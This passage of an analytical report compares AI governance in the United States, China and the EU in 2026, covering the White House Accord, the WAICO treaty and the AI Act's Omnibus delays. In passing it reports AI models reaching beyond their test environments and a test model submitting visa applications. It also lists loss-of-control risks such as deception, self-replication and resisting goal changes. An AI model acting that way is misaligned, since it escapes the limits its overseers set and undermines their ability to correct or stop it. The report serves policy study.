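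Outsiders can hardly check how the scheme works. In August the government and the leading AI companies agreed on the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered, but officials did not publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release details, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of cyber tests could help attackers. But the scheme can hardly reassure the public or foreign buyers if nobody outside it knows what the government examines.

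Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. It requires agencies to use systems that are "steerable, and controllable". Safety researchers would welcome that requirement, but Brookings reports that the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The control the administration wants over AI systems therefore includes freedom from suppliers' restrictions.

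### The Anthropic withdrawal

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Congressional Research Service mentions the suspension of a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities", which suggests that the concern was the same as in the order.

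The two actions are legally compatible, because Trump's disclaimer means only that his order creates no licensing power. Agencies keep the powers they already had. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and according to Lawfare's analysis, the result amounts to a licensing system.

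The withdrawal is the best evidence that the administration will sometimes put security ahead of commercial speed, since the models it stopped were American and among the most capable in the world. It also shows the risk of leaving the details to officials' discretion. Under a statute, companies would normally know in advance what could get a model withdrawn and how to appeal.

For governments that Kratsios had urged to build on American AI, the episode confirmed much of the objection about dependence. A ministry that used Anthropic's models through the company's servers could have lost access because of a decision in Washington that it had no say in. Cameron Kerry of Brookings wrote in July that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. That may be too strong, as the models came back within weeks and many buyers have few alternatives. But the embargo gives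 customers a good reason to keep an open-weight model, possibly a Chinese one, in reserve.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official name for all AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so the Accord is not only about machines that surpass people.

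*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should establish when they train and deploy frontier models. The Accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | What the companies promised in September | Dates they agreed in December |
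|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent unintended access to outside systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
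| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The layered design is sensible because each layer checks the one before it. If engineers miss a model's attempt to break out of a test, the internal team should notice that the monitoring failed. If managers ignore the team, the auditor can tell the board committee. Banks have long used a similar arrangement to control financial risk.

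The arrangement is weaker for AI because each company sets its own minimum standards and chooses its own auditor. On the board committees, the White House promised only that the companies "will aim" to hold a meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it very little to examine, and still meet every deadline.

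Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", and a task force he announced in October is supposed to reinforce that commitment. Officials call it the Super Intelligence Force, and its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). After discussing an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

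They did not explain what would happen to a company that failed. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers, so a company might face legal action if it falsely claimed in public to have complied with the Accord. But under the AI Action Plan, officials were to review the commission's past AI investigations for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation", so a company might reasonably expect leniency.

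Despite these weaknesses, the Accord could produce outside audits sooner than Britain's plan. Burnham wants independent verification to be part of an international compact, which leaders could not adopt before November 2027. The American companies have promised to hire auditors this month. They agreed partly because the administration asked for little else.

### Is it the safety agenda?

These measures may mean that the administration has adopted part of the safety agenda without admitting it. Or it may still care mainly about winning the AI race, and want safety because insecure or unpopular AI would make America more likely to lose.

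The President's statements on AI changed a good deal in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). On 29 September he signed the Accord, comparing it to "a constitution" and praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

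Trump moved from dismissing the danger to accepting that someone must manage it. He did not change his mind about regulation, and the condition about China suggests that US leadership is still his priority. But he made these statements to different audiences within ten weeks, so they are weak evidence of a settled policy.

The main reason to think the administration has adopted some of the safety agenda is that its measures include alignment monitoring, incident reporting and independent auditing, which safety advocates have requested for years. Some of the June order's tasks also resemble those in President Joe Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump repealed on his first day back in office. The task force has commissioned a report from the President's science advisers, and one of its three subjects is "model control and accountability". Kratsios, who had dismissed existential risk at the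 UN, attended the December meeting that set dates for controls on alignment.

But officials and executives still mostly cite security and trust as their reasons. The June order presents cyber defence as a way to enhance "our global AI dominance". At the signing of the Accord, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". Kratsios had made the same argument in New Delhi, where he named lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to adopting AI in America.

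Under both readings, the government would cooperate with companies on cyber risks, so the useful evidence comes from cases where safety meant giving something up. In May the administration shortened its own review to protect America's lead. In June it accepted the loss of two leading models for almost three weeks, but the concern was hacking, which is a security risk by any definition. The Accord places some burdens on companies but does not require them to delay a model, even one that fails its audit. So far the government has not publicly slowed an American company because its model might escape human control.

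The view that the United States pursues safety to help win the race therefore explains the record better, with the Accord's promise to monitor alignment as the main exception. The motive matters less while preventing loss of control and winning the race require the same work, because an auditor who finds a broken control is useful for both. It would matter more if a company found a serious alignment problem in a model just as a Chinese competitor caught up. An administration that feared loss of control would want the company to wait, while one that feared losing the race would have a strong reason to let it go ahead.

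The companies and the President's advisers already disagree about whether more should follow the Accord. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the President with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. The signatories left open turning the measures into law. Under its charter, the task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days from 15 October, to settle how the government should handle the technology, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

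## China: development, sovereignty and a new organisation

Chinese officials combine three of the four framings. They tell developing countries that AI should raise living standards everywhere (welfare) and that every state should help write the rules (multilateral coordination). At home they treat AI as a source of growth and national strength (strategic leadership), much as American officials do. They have also begun to warn about losing control of AI, but these warnings have so far led to little binding policy.

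### Three statements of China's position

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Many in the audience therefore came from developing countries. The longer Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai. Xi spoke there in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, and *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) gives the official text.

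| | Initiative (2023) | Action Plan (2025) | Xi's speech (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Help developing countries catch up in AI and in the capacity to govern it | Build digital infrastructure and spread AI through industry and public services, with support for the global South | Use AI to drive growth; offer developing countries training and shared applications |
| Equal rights of states | Every country may develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system | Respect national sovereignty | Put no country's security above that of others; respect each country's culture |
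| Role of the UN | Discuss a new governing institution within the UN | Treat the UN as the main channel; support its scientific panel and Dialogue | Recognise the UN's "important role" |
| Human control | Keep AI under human control; test systems according to risk | Keep AI safe and controllable; assess risks and share information about threats | Keep AI under human control; prevent "loss of control" |

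The equality in these texts is between states rather than individuals. Small countries can cite it to oppose being excluded from AI, and one-party states to reject criticism of their political systems. The Initiative also opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, a clear reference to American limits on chip sales. Xi made the same complaint in 2026 when he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

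Sovereignty in the Initiative mainly means freedom from interference. The Initiative says that companies selling AI abroad should obey local law, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate opinion or meddle in another country's affairs. These principles protect a state's freedom to make its own rules. China, like the United States, offers technology to states that also want to run AI on systems they control.

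China's position on the UN has shifted slightly. In 2023 it supported talks within the UN about a governing institution, but the organisation it then founded is outside the UN. Officials described it in 2025 as a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Xi's phrase "important role" is weaker than "main channel", though one speech is weak evidence of a change. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reports that a Chinese vice-minister told G20 ministers in September 2026 that the UN should still be the main channel for writing AI standards.

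Xi's speech contained more specific offers than the earlier texts. Over five years China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. It will also help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, and set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. Xi did not commit a specific sum of money to any of these offers. The training amounts to about a thousand places a year, enough to help some ministries but not to build a technical workforce. The weather system may do more good for its cost, because storm warnings help even people who never use a computer.

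### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing, and in his speech the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

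The agreement is a treaty, so it will bind the countries that ratify it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, finds four purposes in its articles: making AI available to all, widening cooperation, closing the AI divide, and addressing AI's risks together. To pursue them, WAICO will build capacity, encourage open-source development, match members that need AI with members that can supply it, and align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI. The duties Magliveras describes mostly concern running the organisation, such as paying a yearly contribution, and none requires members to test AI models or ban particular uses of AI.

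All members belong to a Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The voting works as follows:

1. Two-thirds of all members must be present.
2. The Council tries to reach consensus.
3. If every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

With 29 members, the Council would need 20 present, and 14 of those could carry a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras puts the number at 13, which is just under two-thirds.) With 38 members, it would need 26 present and 18 in favour, so fewer than half of the members could carry a decision. Magliveras mentions no veto for China or anyone else, so on paper the other members could outvote China.

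China could gain more influence through funding than through its vote. The Council will set members' contributions using the scale of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and can consider members' ability to pay. Companies and individuals may also donate if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. A large Chinese company could become an important funder. The agreement also allows WAICO to earn revenue from joint projects.

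#### Who joined and who stayed out

Any state may apply to join WAICO, subject to the Council's approval. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The full list of signatories, which places Russia in Asia, comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

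| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
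| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and every member of the European Union are missing from the list. So are many of the countries WAICO is meant for, including India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Singapore. India's absence matters most, because it speaks for the same developing countries and hosted its own summit for them five months earlier. Far fewer signed than attended the Shanghai conference, which drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

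China still did well in Africa. Thirteen African governments signed a treaty with a budget and a secretariat, while only 12 had endorsed India's New Delhi Declaration, which placed no obligations on them. South Africa and Pakistan, which had not endorsed the Indian declaration, joined WAICO. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's land and people, although China, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for much of that population.

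Countries can join WAICO without taking China's side against the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, at its summit in late June, Brookings reports, and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership. Joining both is sensible for a country that builds no frontier models, since neither group has so far demanded that members leave the other.

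#### Ratification

The WAICO agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). According to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said three days later that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, but he did not name the 38th.

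The low threshold lets the organisation start quickly, but possibly with very few members. With three members, two could hold a meeting and, if they agreed, make a decision. Magliveras warns that an organisation that stayed near that size would defeat its own purpose. That seems unlikely with 38 founding members, but many governments take years to ratify treaties, and China could shape the organisation's early practices before they do.

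### Adoption and control at home

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It targets more than 70 percent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. AI Plus is mostly about using existing systems, while American policy puts more weight on building the most capable ones.

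The plan serves both welfare and leadership. A diagnostic tool in a rural clinic improves care, and millions of such uses create a market for Chinese companies. China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports that officials and experts at the 2026 conference called AI "a key variable to drive high-quality economic growth". Xinhua values the country's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion dollars) in 2025.

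China also had binding rules on generative AI years before most countries. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and protect personal data. They must also uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that could incite subversion of the state. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must register the algorithms with the authorities. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

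Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's data. Social media platforms must check for the labels and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. The rules protect people from faked videos and make it easier for officials to trace where a video came from. In Chinese regulation, one measure often provides both safety for users and control for the state, so the two are hard to separate.

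#### What "loss of control" means in Chinese policy

China addresses the danger most directly in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a government cybersecurity centre and other bodies published in September 2025 under the guidance of the internet regulator. Companies are not required to follow it. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. It adopts preventing loss of control as a principle and considers the possibility of AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and competing with humans for power. It also covers loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which AI could spread. Its remedies include keeping people in charge of critical decisions and able to intervene in an emergency.

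Specialists disagree about how much Xi's speech added to this. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of five analysts, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that it was his first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI. But she doubts that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by it as Western safety researchers, because "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real but modest change. Officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged behind, but they have more reason to engage with it now that those models are near the frontier.

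Both analysts noticed that Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks. The phrase closely follows the framework's categories, so Xi was probably drawing on technical guidance rather than introducing a new idea. That guidance is not yet law. Lu writes that China imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

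One debate at the conference shows why the word is so hard to interpret. According to Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, participants discussed giving humanoid robots identity numbers that would last from the factory to the scrapyard, so that someone could monitor their safety and ethics in real time. Such a system could help to stop a faulty robot, but it could also let the authorities find out where every robot is and what it has recorded.

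### Open models as diplomacy

Open-weight models are China's most convincing evidence that its talk of sharing is not empty. Kenya's health ministry could, for example, download one, adapt it to Swahili and run it on its own computers without paying the developer. No foreign government can switch off that copy, which is attractive after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. At the G20 meeting in September, the Chinese vice-minister called open source an effective way to close the digital divide.

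But the model is only part of the cost. The ministry still needs chips, electricity and engineers, and a language with little training data will remain a problem whoever built the model. Free weights are most useful to countries that already have some technical capacity, such as Brazil and Malaysia, and least useful to those with very little.

Giving models away also makes commercial sense for Chinese companies. Many users would rather rent access than run a large model themselves, so the free version advertises the paid service. Outside programmers find faults in the model and build tools for it, which makes it more useful to customers. Chinese companies also have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, and an open model lets foreign users supply the computing power. Schaefer argues that the popularity of these models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on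 its technology. The White House supports American open models for much the same reason.

Users depend less on an open model than on a service that runs in another country, because they can keep the old version forever and switch if something better appears. Dependence grows later, once a ministry has trained its staff on one family of models, built its software around them and bought chips to match.

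Schaefer also gives two reasons why Chinese companies may stop releasing their best models. Training is becoming so expensive that they need the revenue from closed products, and more capable models are more dangerous if misused. The second reason points to a conflict in Xi's speech, in which he called for both open source and AI that always stays under human control. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot monitor, correct or recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its powerful Kimi K3 model during the conference, so Chinese policy has for now favoured openness. In October, however, the government proposed export controls on some AI technologies.

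### A voice for poorer states, or influence for China

The Chinese case for WAICO starts with an objection to excluding countries from AI and its governance. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's analysis, which contrasts WAICO with an American approach based on export controls and small, closed groups. The institute cites China's submission to the UN, in which China calls development a fundamental human right in the digital era and objects to a few developed countries dictating the rules.

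Some foreign observers accept much of this. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China's offers carry weight with leaders of countries without a frontier laboratory, which is most of the world. Schaefer finds the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, because these countries cannot easily afford the leading American models and had little part in building the existing institutions. WAICO would give them a vote on a Council that can make decisions, whereas the UN Dialogue can only hold discussions.

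The same analysts see a bid for influence. Schaefer describes WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road and asks whether it will produce "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". If members adopted technical standards that Chinese products already meet, those products would become cheaper to buy and rival ones more expensive to adapt.

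Chinese texts support part of this reading. Xi wants countries to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and the WAICO agreement makes this one of WAICO's functions. At the time of the conference, China's internet regulator also published an initiative on AI agents, with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". This principle lets Kenya write stricter privacy rules than China's, but it also leaves other members without grounds to object when a government uses AI to censor its critics or track them in public.

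Costigan doubts that China would keep its promise of cultural diversity where doing so conflicted with its political aims. Her example is Taiwan, which is developing a language model based on its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models. Beijing seems very unlikely to support that project.

The two readings are compatible, because China gains influence only if its offer is worth accepting. A flood warning helps a farmer whatever China's motive. Like China's offer, the American export programme ties help to the donor's technology. The concern about state control is more serious, because the people affected have no seat on the Council. China's principle of equality, which protects governments from outside pressure, does not protect people from their own governments.

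It is not yet clear how much say the other members will have. According to SESEC, WAICO had not yet settled its leadership, and most members have limited technical capacity, so they may rely on Chinese experts even when they have the votes to disagree. The Council must still adopt its rules of procedure, elect a chair and set each country's contribution. It cannot begin until at least two other countries have ratified.

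## The European Union: rights, rules and competitiveness

European law starts with the individual, whereas China's principle is equality between states. The European Union (EU) governs AI mainly because AI can harm people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and it does so through binding law across its 27 member states. *AI Act*, a guide to that law from the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the example of someone who is turned down for a job or a public benefit. This person may never learn whether the decision was fair, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made it.

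None of the four framings starts from such a case. An enforced right to fair treatment would help the rejected applicant, whereas wider access to AI, a UN forum, a method for controlling very capable systems or a European lead over China would not.

The EU also had commercial aims for the AI Act from the start, which matters when judging whether its priorities have recently changed. Lawmakers based the Act on the treaty article that lets them improve the single market, and the Act's stated purposes include the uptake of AI and support for innovation. Common rules also let a company sell the same product in all 27 countries.

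### How the AI Act works

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, although its duties apply in stages. It places heavier duties on uses of AI that could do more harm, and most systems face few or none.

It prohibits nine practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this ban. It also applies the ban to general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

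High-risk uses remain legal under conditions. Some involve sensitive decisions, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Others are safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as surgical robots. Providers of these systems will have to manage the risks, look for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible and show compliance before selling the system. An employer that buys a CV-sorting tool has lighter duties. But it takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on the tool or substantially modifies it, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

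The transparency duties are simpler. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers must mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text.

General-purpose models have their own rules, whatever people use them for. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider to document how it built and tested its model, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". The EU AI Act's *Article 55* uses this term for dangers that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely, harming public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks,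 and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or to consider what models can do as well as how much computing their training used.

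### Loss of control in the code of practice

A legal duty to assess systemic risk means little until someone specifies which risks to assess and how. A voluntary code of practice does this for the companies that sign it. Companies that do not sign still have the duty and must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It names possible causes such as deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and AI systems that create or improve other AI systems. The British institute's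 directors raised much the same concerns with Burnham sixteen months later.

The code sets out a cycle for dealing with them:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, including the four it must always consider.
2. It analyses each one by testing the model and working out how harm could come about.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has already written down and justified.
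4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

A company must complete this cycle before it puts a model on the EU market. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, adds that the company must first send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Independent evaluators must normally also test the model. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a company can skip this testing only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

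Signatories also promise lighter tests during development. This partly answers the objection that rules come too late if they start at release.

Companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. The 15 days start only when the company learns that its model was involved, so this duty has the same gap as Britain's proposal on incident reports.

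Of the six actors compared here, the EU comes closest to making it a legal duty to prevent loss of control. China's safety framework is optional, the White House Accord is only "morally binding", and Britain has no AI bill. The European system shares one weakness with the Seoul commitments in that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. In the EU, however, a regulator sees those criteria and, since August 2026, can act if they are inadequate.

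It is less certain whether the regulator has enough experts to judge them. The drafters recommended 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 for enforcing the Act as a whole. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no rules to enforce but had hired leading specialists through higher pay and active recruitment. The EU is still building comparable expertise to enforce its law.

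### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
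| The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk decisions, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready and many member states had not set up the authorities that would supervise companies. This made complying harder and more expensive than lawmakers had expected. "Simplification is not deregulation," a Commission official said, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025).

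Competitiveness was the other reason. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), traces the package to a report by former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, who argued that excessive regulation puts European companies at a disadvantage. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission wants to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 percent for all businesses, and by 35 percent for small and medium-sized ones, by 2029.

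DIGITALEUROPE, a technology association, states in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called the delay necessary, and telecoms companies wanted a longer one. The American government had also opposed Europe's technology rules. In *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, Clancy (2026) reports relief among banks, which will have to comply when they use AI to decide on loans.

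Lobbying only partly explains the delay, which also had broad political support. Member states' leaders called for "ambitious simplification packages" in October 2025, and the European Parliament's two lead committees backed the amendments by 101 votes to 9. Small businesses wanted guidance and tools for complying with the law more than they wanted changes to it. Citizens and campaign groups disputed the need for any delay.

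### Simplification or a change of priority

The case for calling this simplification is strongest for the delayed dates. A company can hardly prove that its hiring system is robust if nobody has agreed how to measure robustness, and nobody can check the system if there are no inspectors. Lawmakers also chose fixed dates over the Commission's proposal to start the rules only once standards were available, with late 2027 and 2028 as outer limits. Fixed dates make it harder to use slow work on standards to justify further delay.

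But the effects of the delay will last beyond 2027. High-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements, while one that launches a month later could not. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus extends it to products launched during the 16-month delay. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

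Other changes in the Omnibus are unrelated to the late standards. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The Commission had wanted to remove this duty altogether, which it estimated would save companies 222.75 million euros a year, about half of the package's total savings. The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the law on machine safety, where the Commission must write equivalent requirements by August 2028.

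The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical. That is hard to reconcile with its own estimate that they could save up to 429.5 million euros a year. Changing the dates accounts for 68 to 204 million euros of this, or at most about 45 cents for each person in the EU. The estimate covers only administrative costs, so it omits the value of products companies might otherwise have held back and the harm people might suffer in the meantime.

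Lawmakers also strengthened some protections in the Commission's proposal. They added the ban on intimate images and kept a simpler version of a duty the Commission wanted to drop, which requires providers to publicly register systems they judge not to be high-risk. The AI Office gained wide powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its officials can inspect offices, order companies to give them access to systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

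Opinions differ on the overall effect. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues that the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk AI and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents them as help for companies that leaves the law's main provisions in place.

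The Parliament's description is accurate, but competitiveness did become more important. When the Act became expensive to apply, the EU postponed protections for job applicants, borrowers and students, who were central to the Act's original purpose, but not the duties on frontier models. This is perhaps partly because those duties fall on a few companies, most of them American, while many European businesses will have to comply with the postponed high-risk rules. The result is odd for a rights-based law, because for now a frontier-model developer must assess whether people could lose control of its model, but a bank need not meet the Act's requirements for a system that refuses someone a loan.

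### What the EU asks of others

The EU described the same mix of aims at the UN's Geneva Dialogue in July 2026. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement on behalf of the EU and its members, senior Commission official Roberto Viola said that European policy was grounded in international human rights law and that the EU promotes an "AI-first approach" because AI will drive its prosperity and competitiveness. He said trust connects these aims, because people will not adopt technology they distrust. American officials and executives make the same argument, though with far fewer binding rules to back it.

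Viola asked other governments to avoid "a race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technological advances regardless of the consequences. He wanted them to protect children, share information about frontier AI quickly, and keep the UN's scientific panel free from outside pressure. He offered the EU's experience of regulation, but did not ask anyone to copy the AI Act or negotiate a treaty. He did not mention loss of control, although European law already requires frontier developers to address it.

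These requests are modest. The warning about a race to the bottom also lost force on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, when the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the Omnibus. A government that wanted to delay its own rules could now cite the EU as a precedent.

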